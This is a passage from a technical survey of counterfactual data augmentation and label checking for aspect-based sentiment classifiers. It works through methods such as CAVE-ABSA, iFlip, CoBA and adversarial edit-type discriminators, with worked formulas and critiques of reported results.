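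The old and new words are scored separately, without regard to the aspect, so the score does little to prevent wrong antonyms. For example, Xing and colleagues found a "light" laptop changed to a "dark" one in their own output. This edit can pass if the lexicon gives "dark" a negative score.

Another failure leaves the sentence with a mixed opinion. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* gives the example of "The trackpad is nice and smooth", which becomes "The trackpad is poor and smooth". The correct label is unclear because "smooth" is still praise. The four links would probably lead to the same error, because a parser normally links "trackpad" to "nice" and "nice" to "smooth", and the second link is not one of the four. The rule of changing all opinion expressions together helps only if the program finds them all.

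For opinions that depend on common sense, such as "a 2-hour wait", the first factor of the score would be close to zero, so the program would probably discard any flip. This avoids a wrong label, but the classifier is then not trained on such opinions. Xing and colleagues could not reverse 1.4% to 6.6% of their items because those items contained opinions of this kind.

*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing* tests a cruder method that replaces sentiment words near the target aspect with their opposites. Even after filtering, only 76.4% of the sentences had the intended sentiment towards the target, and only 61.8% kept the sentiment towards other aspects unchanged. An external evaluator found mixed or contradictory opinions in 46.7% of them. Adding these sentences to the training data raised accuracy on counterfactual pairs by 1.3 points and lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by 0.4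 points.

Xing and colleagues also used antonyms, but their human judges rejected far fewer sentences. The two error rates are not directly comparable because the judges and criteria differ. Still, Xing and colleagues started from opinion words that people had marked, so their lower error rate suggests that finding the whole opinion is harder than replacing it. The error rate of Fei and colleagues' method is probably between the two, but it is unknown because they report no human check of their training sentences.

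### Rewriting the background

For the second set, the program leaves the opinion about the target alone and changes other words in one of three ways:

- It changes the tense, a pronoun, the punctuation, a quantifier or the form of a word.
- It replaces a neutral word with a synonym or antonym of the same part of speech, after checking in SentiWordNet that the word is neutral.
- It uses Google Translate to translate the sentence into Chinese, French, German, Spanish or Portuguese and back into English.

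The label should stay the same in every case. Fei and colleagues admit that such changes can distort a sentence or make it meaningless. In sentences with many pronouns, they therefore swap only "he" and "she" or change nothing.

Replacing words with antonyms looks riskier than changing pronouns, because a word can be neutral in the lexicon and still decide the label. For example, if the lexicon lists "long" as neutral, the program could turn "a long wait" into "a short wait" and keep the negative label. Even the paper's example of a change in word form, from "heterogeneous" to "homogeneous", reverses the meaning.

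Translating a sentence into another language and back can change the opinion as well as the background, so the program keeps the aspect fixed and tries to restore the opinion. If only part of the opinion expression has changed, the program restores the original wording. If all of it has changed, the program finds the most likely counterpart in the translated sentence and replaces it with the original wording if their sentiment agreement exceeds 0.5.

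Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Counterfactual Data Augmentation Method for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, tested translation through Chinese on its own. It did slightly worse than randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. Accuracy was 82.6% against 83.07% on laptops, 88.12% against 88.21% on restaurants and 84.73% against 84.95% on MAMS. They suggest that translation may break the connection between an opinion and its aspect. The evidence is weak, because the gaps are under half a point and each result comes from only three training runs, but restoring the opinion is a sensible precaution.

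The program keeps a rewrite if its METEOR score is at least 0.25. Fei and colleagues describe METEOR as a measure of fluency, but *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) introduced it to rate machine translations by matching their words to those of a human translation. If m words match, precision is P = m/t and recall is R = m/r, where t is the number of words in the machine translation and r is the number in the human one. METEOR takes a weighted harmonic mean of the two and lowers it if the matched words are in a different order. It can also match synonyms and words with the same stem.

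METEOR therefore needs a reference, and the formula in Fei and colleagues mentions only the rewritten sentence. The obvious reference is the original. Take their own example, in which "The food is fabulous, and anyway we enjoy the journey" becomes "The food tastes fabulous, and overall I enjoy the journey". Seven of the ten words match, so precision, recall and their mean are all 0.7 before any penalty for word order. Two variations show what this number leaves out:

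| Edited sentence | Matching words | Score before penalty | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food tastes fabulous, and overall I enjoy the journey | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | None |
| The food tastes fabulous, and overall me enjoy the journey | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | Ungrammatical |
| The food is awful, and anyway we enjoy the journey | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | Label has changed |

METEOR can help catch a translation that has drifted far from the original, but it doesn't show whether a sentence is good English or still has the same label. It also gives the highest scores to the rewrites that change least, and these add the least variety to the training data.

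Fluency is also hard to check with other automatic methods. Xing and colleagues considered using GPT-2 to choose antonyms by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sentence is under a language model, but decided against it because it was right only 38.4% of the time on a random sample.

### Adding other aspects

For the third set, the program collects short evaluations from all the training sentences. It finds them with the same four links and cuts out the smallest phrase that contains both the aspect and the opinion, such as "a reasonable price". It then compares aspects using vectors from a model such as BERT and assigns each pair a similarity φ between 0 and 1. For each target aspect A, it takes the J other aspects most similar to it, B₁ to B_J, and appends evaluations of them to the sentence. For example, it may add "as well as the attentive service" or "except the noisy ambient" to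 "The seafoods here are the best ever". The label for the seafood stays positive with either ending.

The score is the average similarity between the target and the added aspects:

p_m = (1/J) Σⱼ φ(A, Bⱼ)

The program keeps the sentence if p_m, the average similarity of the added aspects, is above 0.85. For example, two added aspects with similarities of 0.92 and 0.80 average 0.86, so the sentence passes. If the second similarity were 0.76, the average would be 0.84 and the sentence would fail. The score does not measure whether the combined sentence is grammatical or makes sense.

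The additions in ARTS are random, and their sentiment always differs from the target's. Fei and colleagues instead vary the sentiment of the additions, which removes a possible shortcut. If every added ending disagreed with the target, a classifier could learn to judge the ending and give the opposite answer.

Their preference for similar aspects probably makes the sentences more natural, since people who mention the food often mention the service too. But the aspects most similar to "food" may include "meal" and "dishes", and a complaint about the meal is also a complaint about the food, so the label would be wrong. A high threshold makes such near-synonyms more likely.

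### How much data, and how good

These are the thresholds that Fei and colleagues chose, with the approximate size of each set at that threshold:

| Set | Label | Score | Threshold | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed opinions | Changed or kept | Flip score p_a | 0.2 | 10,000 |
| Rewritten backgrounds | Kept | METEOR | 0.25 | 12,500 |
| Added aspects | Kept | Average similarity p_m | 0.85 | 4,000 |

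The original restaurant training set has 3,602 items. The paper does not specify whether the sizes refer to restaurants alone. If they do, the synthetic sentences outnumber the original items by about seven to one.

To choose the thresholds, Fei and colleagues varied each one and measured the accuracy of four models that do not use BERT. Raising a threshold sharply reduced the number of sentences. Accuracy was highest at a middle value. They conclude that a low threshold lets in too many bad sentences, while a high one leaves too few to learn from.

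This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much each effect matters, because changing the threshold alters both quantity and quality. Training on samples of the same size from different thresholds would separate the two effects. "Quality" here means a high score on one of the three formulas, which doesn't guarantee a correct label or a fluent sentence.

Fei and colleagues also added each set of synthetic sentences separately to the original restaurant data. The changed opinions helped most on tests with reversed opinions about the target or the non-target aspects. The added aspects helped most on tests with added aspects and on MAMS. The rewritten backgrounds helped mainly on tests that also had rewritten backgrounds. On every test, each set improved results somewhat, and all three together gave the best results.

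Most of these tests use edits much like those in the training set that improved results on them. The same program produced the rewritten backgrounds for both training and testing, although people inspected the test set afterwards. MAMS is the exception, so its result is the best sign that classifiers trained on added aspects learn something beyond the edit itself.

The sets also differ in size, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of sentence helps most. The largest set contains sentences with rewritten backgrounds, the change that reduced BERT's accuracy least. Its accuracy on these was already almost as high as on ordinary sentences, and training on all three sets raised it by less than one point, compared with 21 points on reversed targets.

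### Training only on label-preserving edits

*Towards Robust Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis through Non-counterfactual Augmentations* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing without flipped opinions altogether. To flip an opinion, a program must first find the words that decide the label, which is especially hard when the opinion is only implied. It can add a complaint about something other than the target without finding those words. Such edits are easy to make, and some clumsiness does little harm as long as the label stays the same.

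They support this with a causal argument much like the definition of counterfactual invariance by Veitch and colleagues. If X is the sentence and Y its label, a classifier's internal representation R(X) should lead to the same label probabilities whatever happens to the spurious features:

p(Y | R(X)) = p(Y | do(s), R(X)) for every value s

Here do(s) means editing the text so that its spurious features take the value s. The core features, which determine the label, do not appear separately in the equation, so a program can train a classifier towards this goal without identifying them. Liu and colleagues also prove that the invariance carries over to other tasks if the training task covers all of those tasks' causal relationships. The proof depends on invariance to every spurious change, but their training data contain only one kind. The equation also does not constrain how predictions respond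 to changes in the core features, so a classifier that always answered "positive" would satisfy it.

Their program adds opposite-sentiment aspects, as ARTS does. Unlike ARTS, it puts them before the sentence half the time instead of always at the end, and nobody corrects the output, which can be awkward. For example, the text added before one laptop complaint includes "the very knowledgeable sales associate and screen size is perfect for portable use".

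Training then uses each original sentence x together with its edited copy x′:

L = −log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′) + α Σ p(c | x) log [p(c | x) / p(c | x′)], with the sum over the three labels c

The first two terms are the ordinary cross-entropy loss for the two sentences. The last is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the classifier gives both sentences the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. Suppose the probabilities for positive, neutral and negative are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for the original, and 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 for the copy. The classifier predicts "positive" for both, but the divergence is 0.24, so training still pushes the two sets of probabilities together. Varying the weight α between 1 and 5 makes little difference.

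Liu and colleagues compared three versions of a classifier based on RoBERTa-large. One trained on the original data alone, one also trained on sentences with the target's opinion reversed, and one used the added aspects and the divergence term. These are the restaurant results in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Test | Original data | With reversed targets | With added aspects and divergence term |
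|---|---|---|---|
| Original items | 86.73 | 85.80 | 87.63 |
| Target reversed | 64.04 | 82.27 | 65.72 |
| Non-targets reversed | 84.82 | 69.91 | 86.04 |
| Aspects added | 87.46 | 82.11 | 89.30 |
| ARTS accuracy | 81.33 | 81.81 | 82.79 |
| ARS | 59.48 | 64.29 | 63.30 |

Training on added aspects improved every result, including those for the two kinds of reversal that were not in the training data. But it added less than two points on reversed targets, the edit that causes the most errors. Training on reversed targets raised that score by 18 points but lowered the score by 15 points when the test reversed the non-target opinions instead. That classifier seems to have learned to react to a changed opinion without checking which aspect it concerned. It still had a slightly higher ARS on restaurants than the classifier trained on added aspects. On laptops, training on added aspects gave the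 higher ARS, 64.58%, compared with 61.55% for reversed targets and 59.06% for the original data alone.

The loss on reversed non-targets conflicts with Fei and colleagues' finding that changed opinions help most on this same edit. Fei and colleagues' set also includes synonym replacements that keep the label, which may discourage a classifier from reacting to every change, and their classifier is more explicitly built to link each aspect to its opinion. Either difference might explain the conflict, but neither paper tests this. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that reversed targets should not be the only edits in the training data, and Fei and colleagues got their best results by combining all three sets.

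The divergence term matters most for the stronger models. With RoBERTa-large, adding the same sentences to ordinary training left the restaurant ARS almost unchanged, at 59.27%, and the divergence term raised it to 63.30%. With BERT, adding the sentences raised the ARS from 50.59% to 57.17%, and the divergence term raised it further to 59.23%.

The divergence term also seems to make the position of the additions less important. When all of them came at the end of the sentence, ordinary training gave a lower ARS of 58.50%, perhaps because the classifier learned to ignore the end of a sentence. With the divergence term, the ARS was 63.05%, almost the same as with mixed positions.

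Liu and colleagues then trained their restaurant classifier further on 10% of the MAMS training data. On MAMS sentences with ARTS-style edits, its ARS was 57.24%, compared with 55.64% for a classifier trained the same way but without their method. The gain is small, and the test used closely related restaurant reviews from a dataset the classifier had already trained on.

Implied opinions remain difficult, although the method sometimes helps with them. It correctly classified "Frankly, the chinese food here is something I can make better at home" as negative towards the food, while the classifiers given ordinary training, whether or not they used the added sentences, labelled it positive.

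## Generating counterfactuals with language models and checking their labels

A program that swaps opinion words for antonyms can do little with "The battery lasts all day", because the whole phrase expresses the praise. A language model can rewrite the phrase so that the battery "drains quickly", which *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* gives as an example of a good edit. The paper also gives a failed attempt to reverse the opinion about "use" in "It is easy to use and has a good display". The result, "It is a bad laptop and has a good display", is more negative than the original but contains no opinion about ease of use.

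Such mistakes are common when a language model is given only an instruction. In the same paper's comparison, prompted rewrites scored 91.3 out of 100 for fluency, against 51.2 for swapped sentiment words. But even among prompted rewrites that had passed a filter, 15.2% did not have the intended sentiment towards the target, and 35.8% changed the sentiment towards another aspect, nearly as many as with swapped words. Label checking is more important when the text is fluent, because bad grammar no longer reveals a bad edit.

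Most earlier generators target the label of the whole text and do not preserve the sentiment towards other aspects. Polyjuice (2021) offers eight kinds of edit, such as negating a sentence or inserting a phrase, and MiCE (2021) looks for minimal edits that change the label. CORE (2022) retrieves text before editing, while DISCO (2023) generates more candidates than it needs and filters them. According to *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), researchers used to check labels with trained encoders such as BERT, but now often use the same language model that wrote the edit.

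### CAVE-ABSA

CAVE-ABSA, which *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing* introduced in July 2026, tries to flip the sentiment towards one aspect and leave everything else alone. It starts by locating the opinion. Each word gets a score for its distance from the aspect, its grammatical connection to the aspect and, optionally, its influence on a classifier's prediction. The program selects the unbroken stretch of words with the highest total. (If no score is negative, the whole sentence always has the highest total, so a working version must also limit the length of the stretch.)

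A generator then rewrites only this stretch of text, with instructions to preserve the aspect's name, the other aspects and all facts. A repair step corrects the grammar.

Next, the program converts both sentences into Abstract Meaning Representation graphs, whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are relations between them, such as who did what. It ignores the part of the graph that covers the target's opinion, which is supposed to change. For the rest, it divides the number of edges the two graphs share by the number that occur in either. If each graph has ten remaining edges and they share nine, the score is 9/11, or about 0.82. This method can detect a lost comparison or a changed cause even when most of the words are the same.

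The edited sentence must also pass six checks:

| Requirement | How the program measures it |
|---|---|
| The target's sentiment flips | Probability that an aspect-level classifier gives to the new label |
| Other aspects keep their sentiment | Average probability that the classifier gives to their original labels |
| The meaning stays close | Cosine similarity between vectors for the two sentences |
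| The edit is small | 1 − d/n, where d is the number of word edits and n the original length |
| The sentence is fluent | exp(−λ × perplexity), where λ is a constant |
| The opinion is not mixed | Rules that look for conflicting words about one aspect, with an optional inference model |

Changing "lasts all day" to "drains quickly" in "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull" replaces two words and deletes one. The original sentence has ten words, so the score, which is higher for smaller edits, is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

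The second check can miss a changed opinion because it uses an average. If a sentence has three other aspects and the classifier gives their original labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20, the average is still 0.70, although the third opinion has probably changed.

The program ranks the surviving candidates by a weighted sum of the scores, including the graph comparison, and keeps the best few. The formula also subtracts a penalty for contradictions, but this can't affect the ranking because the program has already rejected every candidate with a detected contradiction.

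The paper compares CAVE-ABSA with other generators, including one that follows an idea from Wu, Wen and colleagues' 2023 work. That method finds the words that most influence a classifier and has the language model T5 write an opposite expression. All figures are percentages, and the first three columns cover only the sentences that each method kept:

| Method | Target flipped | Other aspects unchanged | Mixed or contradictory | Candidates kept |
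|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 84.8 | 64.2 | 14.6 | 52.7 |
| Influential words and T5 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 10.9 | 63.4 |
| CAVE-ABSA | 92.4 | 91.1 | 4.6 | 68.9 |

When the check on other aspects was removed, slightly more targets flipped (94.1%), but only 69.6% of the sentences left the other aspects unchanged. When a classifier that judges the whole sentence replaced the aspect-level one, 74.8% did. Without the rules against mixed opinions, the program kept more candidates, but 13.8% of them were contradictory.

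The paper then uses CAVE-ABSA's sentence pairs to test four classifiers, with separate scores for sensitivity on the edited aspect and stability on the other aspects.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | Target sensitivity | Non-target stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.6 | 61.3 | 78.4 |
| RoBERTa | 85.4 | 66.8 | 81.7 |
| T5 | 84.1 | 70.5 | 79.2 |
| DeBERTa | 87.2 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

All four classifiers are better at keeping a prediction when it should stay the same than at changing it when it should flip. This fits the ARTS results, where reversed targets also caused the most errors. But some of the measured errors may come from faulty edits. If 7.6% of the edits fail to flip the target's sentiment and 8.9% change another aspect's sentiment, a classifier that reads those sentences correctly is marked wrong. Faulty edits could account for up to about a quarter of DeBERTa's missed flips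 and about half of its instability.

Adding CAVE-ABSA's sentences to the training data raised ordinary accuracy by 1.2 points, to 88.4%, and accuracy on counterfactual pairs by 11.8 points, to 74.6%. Adding sentences from the instruction-only method raised the two accuracies to 87.6% and 68.7%. CAVE-ABSA probably also produced the test pairs for this experiment. If so, part of its lead comes from training the classifier on the same style of edit that appears in the test.

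### When the checker has the same weakness

CAVE-ABSA checks labels with an aspect-level sentiment classifier, the same kind of program it is supposed to test. If the checker recognizes only 72% of correct flips, as DeBERTa does in the table, it discards the other 28%, which are the hardest sentences for such classifiers. A test set built from the remaining sentences would be too easy, and a training set built from them would lack the examples a classifier most needs. A checker that relies on overall tone may also wrongly accept the "bad laptop" sentence as a flip of the opinion about use.

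The figures for CAVE-ABSA's own quality have the same problem because they are based on a classifier's predicted labels, not human judgments. CAVE-ABSA beats the other generators on this measure, but its true rate of wrong labels is unknown.

In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits a text and, if the classifier doesn't predict the desired label, tries again up to five times. Each time it receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words or a written critique. With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor, this changed BERT's prediction on more than 99% of film reviews, compared with 89% to 92% for three earlier methods. Much of the benefit may come from the repeated attempts rather than the feedback. With a smaller editor, feedback that named random words worked almost as well on news articles as the best real feedback (79.4% against 80.2%).

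An edit meant to explain a classifier should change the classifier's answer, but an edit meant for training data should change the correct label, and an edit can do one without the other. Wang and colleagues had the smaller model edit news articles to change BERT's answer, using the best real feedback, and then showed the edited articles to RoBERTa. The edits changed BERT's answer 80.2% of the time but RoBERTa's only 53.6% of the time. An edit that had really moved an article from sports to business should usually change both. On film reviews, the figures were 96.8% for BERT and 90.6% for RoBERTa, so flips of sentiment seem to depend much less on the particular classifier.

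Their training results follow a similar pattern. On film reviews, all six versions of iFlip raised accuracy from 77.93% without counterfactuals to between 87.93% and 93.07%, and human-written counterfactuals raised it to 92.73%. On news, accuracy rose from 66.87% to as much as 81.80%. On natural language inference, however, training on edits to the first sentence of each pair made the classifier slightly less accurate than training without counterfactuals. This happened with all six versions, both on ordinary items and on items that people had rewritten. On the rewritten items, accuracy fell from 33.43% to between 26.98% and 32.98%, while human edits raised it to 50.90%. With three possible labels, random guessing would get about 33%. Accuracy probably fell because the edits often change a classifier's answer without changing the true relation between the sentences, so the edited pairs enter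 the training data with wrong labels.

### How much depends on the judge

*Truth or Twist?* measures how much automatic judges' labels differ from people's. Five language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families rewrote news articles, film review sentences and inference pairs, using two prompting methods. Fifteen judge models labelled the rewritten texts. Ninety native English speakers labelled a sample of 45 texts from each combination of generator, method and dataset, with at least two people per text.

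The measure is the flip rate, the share of edited texts whose label differs from the original's. These are the rates, in percent, for samples from one generator, Qwen2.5-14B, with one of the two methods:

| Judge | News topics | Film sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, the generator itself | 57.8 | 93.3 | 84.4 |
| Phi-4, an unrelated language model | 71.1 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the dataset | 26.7 | 86.7 | 73.3 |
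| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the dataset | 26.7 | 86.7 | 57.8 |
| Human readers | 84.4 | 57.8 | 100.0 |

BERT rejected most of the news edits, while human readers accepted most of them. On film sentiment, every judge counted far more successful flips than people did, so no fixed correction can turn a judge's flip rate into a human one.

Wang and colleagues compared types of judge by the ratio of how often each came closest to the human rate to how often it came furthest from it. Unrelated language models with no training on the dataset did best, with a ratio of 2.17. Judges fine-tuned on the dataset had a ratio of 0.54, although they were usually the most accurate on ordinary test items. For example, BERT scored 95.14 on ordinary news articles and Phi-4 scored 80.49, but Phi-4 was much better at judging edited articles. In ordinary articles, the topic words typically match the topic, whereas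 an edited article may contain words from one topic but be about another.

In one difficult case, the generator had to turn a baseball report into business news. It wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson struck out 14 "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters" and that his team ended a losing streak "in the stock market". The result is still recognisably about baseball, and its correct label is unclear.

The human labels are also an imperfect standard. Readers counted every sampled inference edit as a flip, for all five generators and both methods, and Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords influenced them. Agreement between readers was moderate, with a Cohen's κ of 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The samples are also small, so a flip rate of 80% from 45 texts has a margin of error of about 12 points. But even the best type of judge differed from the human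 rate by 22.78% on average, which sampling error can't easily explain.

The choice of judge also affects training. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on 500 original items plus their edited copies, with labels from different judges. For inference edits by Qwen2.5-7B, BERT reached 44.0% accuracy on counterfactuals with human labels when Qwen2.5-7B also labeled the edits, and 24.9% when RoBERTa labeled them. The sentences were identical, so the 19-point difference came from the labels.

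Judges that agreed more with people did not always produce better training data, though. On ordinary news items, labels from fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa generally helped most, even though these judges agreed with people least. Their labels may have taught the new classifier patterns from the original dataset that help on ordinary test items. On news counterfactuals with human labels, every combination of generator and judge did worse than training on the 500 originals alone, which gave 30.7% accuracy. The same combinations had raised accuracy on ordinary news items from 76.6% to between 77.4% and 88.1%, so testing only on ordinary items can miss a loss on the edits that the method was meant to handle.

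Ravuru and Srivastava use a more cautious method for label-preserving edits. GPT-4o removes a suspicious pattern from a text, ordinary code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from another family, checks that the label is still the same. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets the reasons and a record of its earlier attempts. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their correct label. The code can check only the wording, but that leaves Qwen3-32B less to get wrong. The result may not hold for edits meant to flip the opinion in a text, because no simple program can confirm that the meaning has changed as intended.

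### A labeller that compares the two versions

In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a small number of human labels to train a separate labeller. They generate edits with Polyjuice. These edits may or may not change the label. For example, "This movie is full of grace" can become "full of mistakes", which is negative, or "full of finesse", which is still positive.

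The labeller h looks at both versions. It receives the original text x, the edited text x′, the original's known label y, and the answers that the existing classifier f gives for both texts:

y′ = h(x, x′, y, f(x), f(x′))

The labeller is given the original label, so it only has to determine how the edit affected that label. It can also learn where the classifier tends to make errors. For example, the classifier may label "this movie was supposed to be amazing" as positive because of the last word. After seeing similar errors with human labels, the labeller can correct this one.

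For film sentiment, Balashankar and colleagues trained a labelling model on 100 edits labelled by people, then used it to label another 900. They trained the sentiment classifier further on all 1,000. Its accuracy on new edits of the same kinds was close to its accuracy when people had labelled all 1,000 training edits.

They also steer the generator towards edits that are likely to be informative. The method runs the labeller several times with random parts of the network switched off and looks for disagreement. In its standard form, the score is

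I(x′) = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose one run gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is 0.53. If both runs give 0.5, the score is zero. The method thus prefers edits on which confident versions of the labeller disagree to edits that are merely ambiguous, and a human label for such an edit can settle the disagreement.

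The classifier learned only from film review sentences and their edits, but Balashankar and colleagues also tested it on six other datasets. The table gives error rates in percent:

| Test set | No counterfactuals | Labels from the classifier itself | Pairwise labeller | Pairwise labeller and active generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 9.2 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 15.7 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.4 |
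| Amazon clothing reviews | 20.0 | 20.5 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| SemEval tweets | 15.2 | 15.5 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| IMDB contrast sets | 7.8 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| IMDB human counterfactuals | 13.5 | 13.8 | 10.3 | 9.9 |

The second column of figures shows the circularity problem most clearly. When the classifier labelled its own training edits, its errors rose slightly on every test because the new labels repeated its existing mistakes. The pairwise labeller reduced errors on all six tests, and active generation reduced them further on five. The final error rates were within 1.2 points of those of models trained on 3,400 examples from the test's own domain.

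This is encouraging evidence that good labels help on text from other sources, including text produced without Polyjuice. The six tests are less varied than their number suggests, since three use IMDB film reviews and all six involve classifying the sentiment of a whole text. None checks whether a classifier can separate the opinion about one aspect from the rest.

New kinds of edit also remained difficult. When the training data included all eight Polyjuice edit types, error rates on each type were between 1.4% and 2.2%. Error rates were only slightly higher, at 1.5% to 2.5%, when the labeller had no examples of a type but the classifier still trained on it. When neither had examples of the type, they rose to between 5.0% and 13.3%, still below the 17.4% to 21.4% without counterfactuals. The labeller evidently handles unfamiliar edits better than the classifier does.

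Human labels are also useful only if the sentences make sense. In one example from Balashankar and colleagues' paper, "A dog is embraced by the dog" is labelled positive and its negation negative, although neither expresses a clear opinion about a film. The researchers acknowledge that they did not investigate the quality of the labelled counterfactuals.

### Rebuilding a text from its statements

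*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) allows much larger changes. The program uses GPT-4o-mini to break a text into triples of subject, relation and object. For example, "I love In-N-Out. Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out) and (their burger, feels, incredibly fresh). The program changes the triples that decide the label, keeps those with suspected spurious words, and shuffles or drops some of the rest. It also swaps gendered words. GPT-4o-mini then writes a new text from the edited triples.

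Each of five classifiers lists its five most influential words. A word counts as deciding the label if at least three classifiers list it, and as spurious otherwise. Using several classifiers helps because they find different words influential. In a review that praised a Nancy Drew film, for example, BERT listed "Nancy" while another model listed "enjoyed". On film reviews, accuracy was 95.4% with five classifiers and 93.5% with one.

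Voting removes errors specific to a single model, but not a shortcut that all five learned from the same training data. If most of them rely on a spurious word, the program treats it as a word that decides the label. The checker in CAVE-ABSA can fail in the same way, and CoBA does not check the label of the finished text. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively evaluate the accuracy of the triples or the rebuilt texts.

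CoBA raised BERT's accuracy from 91.5% to 95.4% on film reviews and from 86.2% to 90.1% on inference. On film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the label, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.2%. AutoCAD, an earlier method that makes smaller edits, reached 86.1%, so CoBA's freer rewriting added little on this test. On rewritten inference items, the two methods scored almost the same, 75.8% and 75.6%.

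Much of CoBA's gain on ordinary reviews may have little to do with spurious words. In another test with BERT, Jin and colleagues rebuilt texts directly from the triples "without any modifications" and reached 94.9%. Shuffling the triples raised this to 95.7%, and swapping gendered words lowered it to 92.9%. If "without any modifications" means that the labels also stayed the same, rewording the reviews alone produced 3.4 points of the full method's 3.9-point gain.

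## Adversarial training with a discriminator that guesses the edit type

The edit that produced each synthetic sentence is known. Data augmentation does not use this information, but Fei and colleagues do. They train a small network, the type discriminator, to predict whether an edit changed the opinion about the target, rewrote the background or added other aspects. At the same time, they train the sentiment classifier to make these predictions fail. If the classifier's representations contain no information about the edit, similar edits should not disturb its predictions later.

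### Two classifiers and a matcher

Training uses two sentiment classifiers of the same design. One reads an original sentence and the other a synthetic one. Each predicts the sentiment towards the target aspect and produces a representation r with three parts: a vector for the whole sentence, a summary that gives more weight to words relevant to the aspect, and a vector pooled from a layer that passes information along grammatical links.

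A "matcher" joins the representation of the original, r_o, and that of the synthetic sentence, r_s, into one long vector:

v = [r_o ; r_s ; r_o − r_s ; r_o ⊙ r_s]

The semicolons denote concatenation, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If r had only two entries, with r_o = (0.9, 0.2) and r_s = (−0.8, 0.2), the difference would be (1.7, 0) and the product (−0.72, 0.04). Together, they show that the first entry has changed sign and the second has not changed. The matcher has no trainable parameters and only puts the comparison in a form the discriminator can use easily. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, combine two sentences in the same way and credit the method to a 2016 paper by Mou and colleagues.

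The real vectors are much longer. Based on the layer sizes Fei and colleagues give, r has 768 + 300 + 300 = 1,368 entries, and v has four times as many, or 5,472.

The discriminator takes v and assigns a probability to each of the three edit types. It does not separate real text from synthetic text, which would be trivial because the first part of v always comes from an original sentence and the second always from a synthetic one. The training can therefore remove only traces that differ between the edits, such as an inserted "not" or an extra phrase at the end of the sentence. If all three edits introduce the same flaw, such as clumsy grammar, that flaw doesn't help the discriminator tell them apart, so the training doesn't push the classifier to ignore it.

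### The loss and gradient reversal

Let t be the true edit type and D(t | v) the probability that the discriminator gives it. There are two cross-entropy losses, one for edit types and one for sentiment:

L_type = −Σ log D(t | v)

L_sent = −Σ log p(y | X, A)

The discriminator's weights change so as to minimise L_type. The classifiers' weights change so as to minimise

L_sent − 0.6 L_type

The minus sign rewards the classifiers when the discriminator does badly. Fei and colleagues write this as a single min-max expression divided by the number of training sentences, and report choosing the weight 0.6 in preliminary experiments. They alternate this adversarial training with ordinary training of the two classifiers, but don't give the ratio.

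The idea goes back to the domain-adversarial training of Ganin and colleagues, whose discriminator guessed where a text came from. Fei and colleagues don't cite that work or name its gradient reversal layer, but their loss has the same form. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) multiply the gradient from the discriminator by −λ, so λ sets the strength of the reversal.

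For example, suppose that a small increase in one of the encoder's weights would lower L_sent at a rate of 2 and L_type at a rate of 5. Training on sentiment alone would increase the weight. With a reversal strength of 0.6, the combined loss changes at a rate of −2 + 0.6 × 5 = +1, so training decreases the weight instead. The encoder loses some accuracy on sentiment because increasing the weight would have helped the discriminator even more.

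### What chance looks like with three unequal sets

If the training worked perfectly, v would contain no information about the edit type. With three equally common types, the discriminator could then do no better than give each a probability of 1/3, for an average loss of ln 3, or about 1.099.

The three synthetic sets are not equal, however. They contain about 10,000 changed opinions, 12,500 rewritten backgrounds and 4,000 sentences with added aspects. If training draws on them in proportion to their size, the best blind guess is 0.377, 0.472 and 0.151, and the average loss is

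−(0.377 ln 0.377 + 0.472 ln 0.472 + 0.151 ln 0.151) ≈ 1.008

A discriminator that always answers "rewritten background" is right 47% of the time, so an accuracy of 47% would not be a sign that edit types leak through, although it is well above one in three. A loss of 1.05 is worse than that of the best blind guess, and would mean that the discriminator had not adapted to the latest changes in the classifiers, not that the edit types were successfully hidden. A discriminator that does worse than chance can even reveal information. Elazar and Goldberg, whose discriminators choose between two classes, treat an accuracy below 50% as just as informative as one above it, since the answers could be reversed.

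### Why label flips cannot stay hidden

If the classifiers are fully accurate, the edit type cannot be completely hidden from the discriminator. Rewritten backgrounds and added aspects keep the label, so only a changed opinion can flip it. If each synthetic sentence enters the matcher with its own original and both classifiers are always right, different predictions for the two sentences mean that the edit changed the opinion. The discriminator can detect this because r includes the whole-sentence vector and the aspect summary, which the classifiers use to make their predictions.

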